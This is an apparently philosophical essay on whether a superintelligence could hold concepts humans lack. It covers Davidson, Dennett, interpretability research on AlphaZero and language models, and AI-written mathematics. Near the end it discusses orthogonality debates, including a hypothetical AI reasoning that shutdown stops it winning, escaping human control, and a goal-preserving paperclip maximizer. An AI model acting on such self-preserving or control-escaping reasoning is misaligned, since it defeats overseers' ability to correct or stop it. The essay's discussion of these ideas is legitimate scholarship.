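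Mathematics already has an explanation that nobody can read in full. In 2016 Marijn Heule and two colleagues used a computer to settle whether all whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the two smaller ones add up to the square of the largest. Such a colouring is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for those from 1 to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, which would take a person roughly 250,000 years to read as text. A computer can check it, though, and mathematicians understand both the question and the method.

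Deutsch could answer that someone may find a shorter explanation, or that understanding the method is enough. But if his argument relies on the computer's help, he has to say how much the person must still understand. Someone who trusts a machine's result can know that it is true without understanding why.

Edward gives a more everyday example of the same gap. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, but the child can't follow the explanation, even with demonstrations on the board. The child has every concept the explanation uses, including king, move and checkmate, but can't keep track of how they fit together. Similarly, a superintelligence that used only familiar concepts could still be beyond us if its thoughts were too long or intricate.

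Much of the disagreement between Nagel and Deutsch depends on who "we" are. On Edward's reading, Nagel wouldn't count a person whose faculties had been dramatically improved as one of us. Deutsch includes whatever computers can add to a person. As it bears on the singularity, the missing-concepts claim is about people with roughly today's brains and lifespans. It is quite plausible for them, though Deutsch may be right that no truth is closed to every possible extension of a human mind.

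### Davidson's case against unrecognizable thought

If a superintelligence had concepts we lack, we could still describe it as having concepts. The indescribability claim denies even that. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gave the best-known argument that this makes no sense. He was writing about other people and cultures, not machines, and his target was the idea that they might see the world through a completely different system of concepts. His argument goes roughly as follows:

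1. Systems of concepts go with languages, and two systems differ only if their languages can't be translated into each other.
2. A completely alien system of concepts would therefore belong to a language that we couldn't translate at all.
3. To recognize it as a language, we would need some test that doesn't depend on translating it.
4. The only candidate is that its sentences are largely true.
5. But we don't understand what it is for sentences in another language to be true, except by translating them into our own.
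6. So we can make no sense of a completely alien system of concepts.

The fourth step rules out two popular metaphors. Some philosophers say that a system of concepts organizes the world or our experience. But only a group of things can be organized. You can arrange the shirts and shoes in a closet, but not the closet itself. If two languages organize the same things, we can translate at least their words for those things. Other philosophers say that a system of concepts fits experience. Davidson replies that saying a theory fits all possible evidence just means that it is true.

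For the fifth step, Davidson relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's requirement for a theory of truth. A theory of truth for German, for example, has to imply that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the German sentence. Davidson thinks this requirement captures our best understanding of truth, and that there is little hope of separating truth from translation.

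Davidson then considers languages that we can translate only in part. To find out what speakers mean, we need to know what they believe, but we mostly learn what they believe from what they say. We can begin only by assuming that they are right about most things. If a friend with good eyesight sees a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", he probably uses the word differently from you. (Both boats have two masts, and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands.) You can work this out because you and he agree about almost everything else. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours.

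Applied to AI, the argument implies that if we couldn't interpret anything a machine did, we would have no grounds for calling its activity thought.

Davidson considers an objection that fits recursive self-improvement well. Saturnian might be translatable into English, and Plutonian into Saturnian, but not Plutonian into English. A long enough chain of such languages might lead to one that is completely alien to us. Similarly, each AI system might understand its successor while people understood only the first few. Davidson responds by asking how we would know that a Saturnian speaker was translating Plutonian at all. If the speaker told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood him correctly.

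That reply is weaker for AI systems, because we could test the translator. We could give it texts in languages we know. If it translated a message in the unknown language as a description of a new kind of battery, we could also try to build the battery. If its translations kept passing such tests, we would have good evidence that the unknown language was a language, even if most of it stayed untranslated. But we would have translated the part about batteries, so the language would not be completely alien. The test therefore supports the missing-concepts claim but not the indescribability claim.

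Nagel regards Davidson as an idealist who limits what exists to what we can express. The philosopher Alan Thomas, in *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos*, summarizes Nagel's complaint as a refusal to cut "reality down to our size". The example of the nine-year-olds supports Nagel here too, since someone lecturing on relativity would still be thinking even though they could not interpret the lecture.

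Edward defends Davidson against the charge of idealism. Davidson claims that any truth expressible in another language can be expressed in ours, but he doesn't claim that we would understand it. The child at the chessboard speaks a language in which the checkmate can be fully explained, but still can't follow the explanation. Davidson can therefore accept that a superintelligence might know things that no person could understand.

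Davidson argues convincingly that we can't have good reason to call something a mind if we have no way to interpret what it does. His further conclusion, that such a mind is impossible, depends on the fifth step, which says that truth in a language makes no sense apart from translation. If that step fails, minds we couldn't recognize might exist, though nobody could ever identify one. The first step is also doubtful for machines, since Deep Blue had no language to translate, yet people could easily say what it was trying to do.

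### Goals without translation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way to understand minds that doesn't require translation, which he called the *intentional stance*. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works on people, animals and chess programs, whatever they are made of. In his essay *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argued that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs and desires.

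Dennett tested the idea on imaginary Martians intelligent enough to predict everything people do from physics alone, without any notion of belief. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and correctly predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. Dennett says they have still missed a real pattern in the world unless they also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

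Dennett then has a Martian and an Earthling compete to predict what will happen. They watch a woman answer the telephone and hear her ask her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss, to bring some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive at the house and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating the paths of an immense number of particles, so the Earthling's quick success looks like magic to the Martian.

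The Martians are far more advanced than we are, but our concepts still describe something real that they have overlooked. If we were instead describing a superintelligence, it might have no use for the words "belief" and "goal", and those words might still be true of it, just as a whale is a mammal even though no whale has the concept of a mammal. Showing that a superintelligence would describe itself differently doesn't show that our concepts would fail to describe it.

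On Dennett's view, if we can reliably predict that a system will win whatever its opponent does, as in the chess reply, then treating it as wanting to win is a successful use of the intentional stance. So the concept of a goal still applies to a system that is predictable in this way. But the stance doesn't help with a system whose behaviour doesn't fit any goal we can think of.

The philosopher David Roden thinks we should take that possibility seriously. In *Posthuman Life* (2014) he defends the *disconnection thesis*. People depend on a vast network of languages, institutions, tools and domesticated animals, which in turn depends on people. According to Roden, a descendant of this network becomes posthuman when it breaks away and can function outside it. An AI system that maintained its own hardware and pursued its own ends without people would be one example. Such a system wouldn't have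 to be more intelligent than a person, so disconnection doesn't by itself establish the height claim or the opacity claim.

Roden thinks the thesis leaves open what posthumans would be like. He rejects philosophical claims, such as Davidson's, that we must be able to interpret any thinking being. In his view, we might be able to understand posthumans once they existed, but we can't set limits in advance on what they could be like. We might have to make some, or become posthuman ourselves, to find out.

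Roden supports this with the example of a "hyperplastic" being, which can rewrite any part of its own body or mind at will. We usually explain people's behavior by their beliefs and desires, which last for a while and have fairly regular effects. A hyperplastic being couldn't use such explanations to plan changes to itself. Even if it knew that it believed something, it couldn't infer from this which parts to alter or what the altered parts would do later. Roden suggests that it might therefore do without the idea of belief, and that others might be unable to interpret it in such terms.

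The last inference is hasty, for the same reason that Dennett's Martians could be wrong about stockbrokers. A patient's family can still predict what she will do after brain surgery, even though the surgeon doesn't decide where to cut by asking what she believes. How well we could predict the being depends on how much of it stays the same. If it rewrote its memory and methods every hour but kept its goals, we could still predict its results as we predict Deep Blue's. If it also rewrote its goals every hour, the intentional stance would be useless for predicting anything more than an hour ahead.

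Roden's view is that we have no guarantee that our psychological concepts would apply. This is easier to defend than the indescribability claim, that none of our concepts would apply, because it concerns only the limits of our knowledge and makes no sweeping statement about a being nobody has met.

### In what sense would it be above us?

If no human concept applied to a superintelligence, it wouldn't be more intelligent than a human, because "more intelligent than a human" is a human concept. It also wouldn't be a system, or advanced, or the result of self-improvement. We couldn't even call it indescribable, since that is a description too. Vinge ends his essay with Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it passes beyond the scale of our comprehension, but even this remark relies on the human concepts of mind and scale.

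One could avoid the contradiction by claiming that only psychological concepts fail to describe the system, while general concepts such as existence, number and cause still apply. But "intelligent" is a psychological concept, so anyone who claims this needs another way to say that the system is superior to us.

We could rank such a system by results alone. If it wins more games, proves more theorems and designs better bridges than people do, it ranks above them, without any mention of its intelligence. We can already compare natural selection with engineers this way. It has no beliefs or plans, but it has produced flying insects that no engineer can match, so we can say that it literally outperforms engineers at this task.

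But ranking systems by results alone would make a hurricane superhuman at demolition, since it can knock down more houses in a day than any demolition firm. Few people would call it that, because a hurricane isn't trying to knock down houses. If the houses had been stronger, it wouldn't have looked for another method. A demolition firm would, and so would Deep Blue if you blocked its attack. To exclude the hurricane, we have to ask whether a system would find other routes to the same result. Dennett would describe a system that reliably does so as having a goal, so excluding the hurricane brings back a psychological concept.

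Someone also has to choose which results count and recognize them when they appear. A computer can check a proof only if the proof is in a formal language that people have designed. If a system solved problems that we couldn't state, a ranking by results wouldn't count them. So the ranking covers only the part of a system's ability that overlaps with human interests. People who disagree about how to measure intelligence would also disagree about which tasks to use.

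It is still consistent to hold that a system might outperform people at nearly every intellectual task they could set it, through processes that "belief", "reasoning" and other psychological words describe badly. That would establish the height claim and a limited kind of opacity. But "task", "solve" and "outperform" would still apply to the system, so the indescribability claim would be false of it.

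Vinge himself sometimes argued in this more careful way, naming a concept, saying what it depends on, and explaining why that condition might not hold. He thought the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds with only slow connections between them. That assumption would fail if minds had fast connections and could merge. He still expected knowledge, memory and thought to survive.

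### What improves in self-improvement?

Vinge also expected the concept of the self to become harder to apply once pieces of an ego could be copied and merged. If a million copies of a system shared their memories continuously, we might be unable to say whether there was one mind or a million. But we could still say how many copies were running, what each was doing and how quickly they exchanged information. A concept can break down even when nothing about the situation is mysterious, as when we try to count the clouds on an overcast day.

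The word "self" also appears in "recursive self-improvement", the mechanism that is supposed to produce the singularity. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what it refers to. A person who learns French is the same person afterwards, but when Anthropic uses one Claude model to help build the next, the older model learns nothing and may soon be retired. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain compares the new system to a child, which then produces a child of its own. On this picture, recursive self-improvement occurs across generations of systems, not within any one system.

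The boundary of the "self" can also be drawn in other places. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes AI systems that revise their own outputs, train on data they have generated, or carry out AI research. It distinguishes systems that improve their behaviour in use, their training, the evaluator that judges them, or the research process. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist quoted in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, would draw the boundary much more widely. He says a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its training and its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. The "self" would then have to include chip factories and, for now, the people who run them.

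If the system's boundary is wide enough, self-improvement is common. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, uses "weak recursion" for cases where a technology is a key input to making more or better versions of itself. By that standard, human industry has been improving itself for thousands of years. If the boundary includes only a single trained model, today's AI development hardly counts as self-improvement.

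*Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026) argues that the term sounds technical but has no technical definition. The word "self" is loose, but the idea doesn't depend on it. The growth models avoid it by tracking the ability of the best system available at each date, whichever system that is.

Salvaggio's own, more practical worry is that a loop that feeds on its own output will repeat itself unless something varied comes in from outside. Today's AI agents mostly run as many copies of the same trained model. Like Ord, he compares the loop to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, but he is interested in the noise rather than the rising volume that interested Ord. He quotes a line from Chen and colleagues, that every improvement loop is "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". If people still supply the judgement, they are part of whatever is improving.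 Experiments are needed to find out how much of it AI systems could supply for themselves, because the concept of a self doesn't settle that question.

Zittrain raises a problem that does concern concepts. Each new AI system might be asked to refine the definition of "better" before building its successor. Even with a fixed definition, steps that all count as improvements may not add up to progress. Suppose three systems have these scores:

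| System | Mathematics | Writing | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose also that a successor counts as better if it is ahead in two of the three skills. B is then better than A, because it is ahead in writing and experiments. C is better than B, because it is ahead in mathematics and writing. But A is better than C, because it is ahead in mathematics and experiments. A line of systems could therefore go from A to B to C and back to A, and every step would count as an improvement even though the line ends with the system it started from.

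If the definition of "better" also changed slightly from one generation to the next, successive systems could change a great deal without returning to an earlier state. Each system might correctly judge itself better than the one before by its own standard. After fifty generations, that standard might be one that no person could recognize or apply. To say that the fiftieth system was far above the first, we would need a standard that applied to both and that we understood.

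## What do today's AI systems show about concepts humans lack?

Philosophers have argued over whether a mind could have concepts that no person could grasp. Researchers can now test part of this question by looking inside AI systems that outperform people at some task. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo surprised Lee and the commentators with its 37th move. The move alone doesn't show whether the program had picked up a pattern for which no player had a concept or had looked further ahead using familiar concepts.

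### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task. When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on those numbers, so that the weighted sum shows how strongly the concept is present.

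To find the weights, Schut and colleagues compared the line AlphaZero preferred with lines it considered and rejected. Suppose a layer produces the numbers 3, 1 and 5 for a position in the preferred line, and 3, 4 and 2 for one in a rejected line. A weight of 1 on the third number and 0 on the others gives the positions scores of 5 and 2, which separates them. They searched for weights that separated the positions at every step of the line, and favoured solutions with few nonzero weights. They used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas it had learned late in training.

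Many of the resulting candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them. The first checked whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

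The second filter tested for novelty. Positions from AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity in the network than positions from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activity from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 18 of every thousand original candidates.

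Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
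|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, did not change on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but their published counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation, so the gain is less certain than they report. They call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the grandmasters may only have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles could have tested this. Schut and colleagues did make such a comparison for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from ones that illustrated a concept.

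One puzzle shows what a new concept can look like. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice loses. A club player knows every idea in this plan, including provoking a weakness and sacrificing a piece, but the combination is new and goes against the usual advice about protecting valuable pieces.

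Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. Still, the grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four. So people can begin to use a machine's concept before anyone can define it, much as children recognize dogs before they can say what makes something a dog.

The study can't show whether AlphaZero has concepts that are impossible to teach. To filter out noise, Schut and colleagues discarded any concept that the earlier version of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples, so they would have discarded unteachable concepts too. The concepts on which the grandmasters failed to improve might be beyond human players, but with four puzzles per concept before and after instruction, bad luck would explain the results equally well.

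### Concepts that any mind might need

AlphaZero also appears to have acquired many human concepts, although it never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could use the activity of its network to accurately predict many of the concepts people use to describe a position. We would expect this if some ideas, such as the safety of the king, are useful to anyone who wants to win at chess. But it doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses those concepts to choose its moves.

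The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed, extends this idea to the world as a whole. No one could keep track of the more than 10^22 molecules in a litre of air, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure are enough to predict whether a sealed bottle will burst. Most details of the molecules' motion make no difference to anything far away. Any mind with limited memory, whether evolved or built, would do well to keep the same few quantities and ignore the rest.

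If the hypothesis is right, a superintelligence would probably share many of our concepts, because the structure of the world makes them useful. It might still have others that we lack, because usefulness also depends on what a mind can observe and what it is trying to do. A system that could measure and control individual molecules might have much less use for temperature.

### Do AI models converge?

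In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea about neural networks, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations become more alike and approach a common statistical model of reality, even if the models have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues tested this by measuring whether different models place similar things close together.

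One way to do this is to give an image model 1,000 photographs and a language model their captions. Each model converts every item into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. For a photograph of a beagle, the researcher finds the ten nearest photographs in the image model and the ten captions nearest to the beagle's caption in the language model. If seven of those captions belong to the ten photographs, the overlap is 70 per cent. Two unrelated models would overlap by about 1 per cent.

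According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the evidence that models converge is already overwhelming, but researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. Others doubt that similarity scores between models show convergence at all. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can get higher scores simply because they are larger. One reason is that researchers often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of another. Two 10-layer models have 100 pairs of layers to compare, while two 50-layer models have 2,500, which gives many more chances of a high score by luck.

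To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that items no longer corresponded, as if each photograph had the wrong caption. Any similarity that remained had to come from the method of measurement. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the points disappeared. Items that were neighbours in one model were still neighbours in the others, but the distances between them differed.

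Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers can itself remove a trend, so overall convergence remains an open question. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) raises the more basic problem that nobody can say whether two representations are the same without first specifying which differences matter. A very permissive standard makes almost any two models match on a small enough sample, while a very strict one rules out matches between models that differ in size or design.

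Networks can also be alike before they learn anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. On a common measure of similarity, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found that size inflates this measure, among others, so the exact figures may mean little. But a score of 0.612 is not evidence of learned agreement if untrained models score higher. The trained models were also most alike in how they processed their input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

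The most secure finding is that models with different designs tend to group the same things together, which gives modest support to the natural abstraction hypothesis. But a concept involves more than grouping. Two doctors, for example, may agree on which patients have similar symptoms and still disagree about what is wrong with them.

### What a language model can put into words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen. They start from the premise that these concepts differ even where they seem to match. In 2017 OpenAI found one unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think such names make researchers too confident that they have found a human concept. They would give the machine's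 version its own label, as a reminder that it probably differs from ours in ways nobody has yet discovered.

Hewitt and colleagues' remedy is to coin new words that people and machines can share. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers add an invented word and adjust only that word's numbers until prompts containing it produce the desired kind of answer. They made one word for a human idea of how long an answer should be and another for how varied answers should be. They also made a word for the model's own standard of a good answer, which people can use in prompts to see what kind of answer meets that standard.

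Hewitt and colleagues respond to the objection that existing words are enough by arguing that life would be difficult if we had to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and that short words can be combined into new ones, such as "houseboat". But they concede that it might be possible to describe any concept at length in ordinary language. Their case is therefore more about convenience than about concepts beyond human reach.

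They also reject the view that larger models will come to share our concepts automatically. One reason they give is that superhuman systems can, by definition, do things we don't know how to do. This reason is less convincing, because a gap in ability implies a gap in concepts only if the extra ability depends on new concepts, as it seems to in AlphaZero's case. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster than anyone can, but this requires no concept that a schoolchild lacks.

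In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined which parts of a model's internal activity it can put into words, mainly studying Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they identified the pattern of activity that, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They could then look for these patterns while the model was doing something else.

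The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The pattern for "spider" appears before the model produces its answer, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. In a set of 50 such prompts, replacing the unstated intermediate step produced the answer that fit the replacement in 70 per cent of trials.

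These patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and about 25 are typically active at once. For a typical concept, they carry only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the model's representation. Yet this small part has most of the influence on what the model can report. In one test, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Replacing only this part of the representation put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the rest was replaced instead.

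The model uses the other activity without naming it. When the model read a Spanish passage, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

Gurnee and colleagues report that the features outside the nameable part mostly do low-level work, such as tracking grammar, so it would be a mistake to conclude that 90 per cent of the model's thinking is in alien concepts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to how our brains adjust our posture without our noticing. But the method would also miss any high-level concept that had no word, because it searches for patterns tied to single entries in the model's vocabulary, which comes from human text. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge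 that it can miss even ideas that take several entries to express. To find a concept like the one behind AlphaZero's bishop retreat, researchers need a method that doesn't start from words.

### Checking a proof without understanding it

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, with claimed full or partial solutions to hundreds of open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One claimed result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says a person who had done this would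 get an instant Fields Medal.

OpenAI also published versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the previous ones. About 300 results were checked this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics*. The next day the company withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes a company representative as saying that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

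Even when Lean accepts a proof, people have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A theorem about all objects with some property is easy to prove if the definition accidentally excludes every object. People can check the statement and its definitions by reading them, without following the proof. If the statement and definitions are right, mathematicians can know that the theorem is true without knowing why, as with the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples.

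Many mathematicians care more about why a result is true. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Others fear that mathematicians won't be able to build on results whose origins they don't understand. Before the October release, more than two dozen Fields medallists warned in an open letter that the race to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics has since urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

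An unreadable paper may contain an idea no person has had, or it may be badly written. Bad writing is the more likely explanation for many of these manuscripts, since researchers found nonsensical explanations in some of them, and a model can learn to produce correct proofs without learning to explain them. The Lean proofs are more informative, because any new concept in them is defined using simpler ones, which lead back to concepts mathematicians already have. So even a Lean proof that nobody can follow doesn't depend on a concept that can't be expressed in human terms. If mathematicians study the checked proofs for a year or two and still can't extract their main ideas, that will be better evidence for the missing-concepts claim than their first reactions.

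### Systems that learned from people

All of these systems learned from something people made. AlphaZero trained without human games, but people invented chess and decided what counts as winning. Language models learn from human writing, and image models learn from photographs of things people chose to photograph. OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had posed. When such systems share our concepts, we can't easily tell whether those concepts reflect the structure of the world or our influence on the training. A better test of the natural abstraction hypothesis would use a system that learned from raw measurements of nature, with no human labels or text.

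None of the systems is far beyond people in general ability, either. AlphaZero plays only board games. Schut and colleagues chose world champions as pupils because they suspected only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn what AlphaZero had found. If a system were far beyond every expert in every field, there might be no one close enough to its level to learn from it.

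## Would human life and its conditions mean anything to such a being?

The question of whether human life would "mean anything" to a superintelligence could be about whether it would understand the conditions of human life, care about them or live under them itself. These are separate things. A male obstetrician can understand labour pains and care about relieving them, although he will never have any. A torturer may understand pain and be able to feel it himself, but not care about his victim's. Similarly, a superintelligence might understand death perfectly without caring who dies, or care about our deaths without having to expect its own.

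### Could it know what grief is like?

Nagel (1974) argued in *What is it like to be a bat?* that some facts are accessible only from a particular point of view. Bats find their way by sonar, a sense we don't have. If you imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in your mouth, you learn only what it would be like for you to behave like a bat. To form an idea of what it is like for the bat, you would have to take up its point of view, at least roughly.

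Nagel also considered the reverse case, in which Martians study us and might be unable to conceive of our experiences. They would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise that it is like to be human, and we know this because we know what it is like. A superintelligence might be in the same position as the Martians. It could describe everything that happens in a widow's brain, predict which streets she will avoid and choose the words most likely to comfort her, without knowing what her grief is like.

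More science might not help. Nagel says a Martian without eyes could understand lightning, because lightning is more than the way it looks to us. But leaving out how grief feels to the widow leaves out the grief itself. The philosopher David Lewis answered a similar argument by saying that people who have an experience for the first time learn no new fact and only gain abilities, such as imagining the experience and recognizing it when it returns. On Lewis's view, a superintelligence could know every fact about grief and lack only these abilities. On either view, it wouldn't know grief as people do.

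Understanding of this kind comes in degrees. Nagel noted that some blind people detect objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and might be able to imagine a little of what sonar is like. He proposed an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to beings that can't have them. It might convey, for example, that grief comes in waves or makes other concerns seem trivial. He expected such descriptions always to leave something out. Language models learn from a vast number of them, much as a person blind from birth might read everything ever written about colour. The models might also have no point of view at all. Nagel left open whether a robot could behave like a person and experience nothing, and thought we couldn't settle this just by analysing the concept of experience.

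A being that could redesign itself would have other ways to learn what grief is like. It could simulate a grieving person, but the simulated person would feel the grief while the being only observed it. It could also rebuild part of itself to work like a human mind and grieve for a while. Whether it still knew what grief was like after changing back would depend on what its usual mind could remember or imagine.

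An obstetrician can treat patients well without ever having given birth. A superintelligence could likewise look after hungry people without knowing how hunger feels, provided it knew hunger was bad for them and cared.

### Can any intelligence have any goal?

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence therefore need not be kind, though we tend to expect wisdom and kindness to grow together. It might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay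 intelligent for long.

The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, a system could learn everything about human suffering and still have no reason to prevent it. But Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs motivate the people who hold them, a stronger desire could override those beliefs, or a highly intelligent system might never acquire them.

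Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This preference may well be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at arranging his life so that all his pains fell on Tuesdays.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a superintelligence with bizarre goals is possible, but objects that people who worry about AI move from this to the much stronger claim that such goals are likely. The objection is fair, because the possibility shows only that we can't infer kindness from intelligence. How likely a superintelligence is to care about people depends on where it gets its goals and whether it would keep them.

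### Would reflection lead it to morality?

Kant, unlike Hume, thought that more rational beings understand better what is right and are more strongly moved to do it. Chalmers used this contrast in his paper on the singularity. If Kant was right, a superintelligence might be moral simply because it was rational, whereas on Hume's view its values would depend on what its makers gave it. *The domain of orthogonality* makes a Kantian argument that if moral truths motivate anyone who understands them, many of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom allows are impossible.

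Bostrom answers that a system could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths. This protects his thesis, but such a system sounds less like a superintelligence, which is supposed to surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, presumably including moral philosophy.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this tension to object to the common argument that AI threatens humanity because a superintelligence would escape our control and could have any goal. They say the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape our control, the system needs general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. An adult playing chess with a child, for instance, may decide that it is better to let the child win. But the claim that the system could have any goal is plausible only for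 instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find the means to a given end without questioning the end.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. According to those who fear such systems, it could work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to suppose that the program could have the first sort of thought but not the second.

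The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the program could consider all these thoughts without accepting them. A more intelligent being is, for example, less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. If "important" means important for winning at Go, then nothing is more important than winning. If it means important for human welfare, the program can agree that many things are more important than winning and still keep playing.

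Reflecting on its goal wouldn't usually lead it to adopt another either, because it would have to judge the alternatives by the goal it already had. Häggström imagines an AI system whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, and which is considering whether to protect ecosystems instead. It would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would nearly always be its present one. An exception would be if a more powerful AI that could read its code promised to maintain 10^17 paperclips if the system switched to protecting ecosystems, and threatened otherwise to destroy the system and every paperclip it came across. The system would then switch, because switching would lead to more paperclips.

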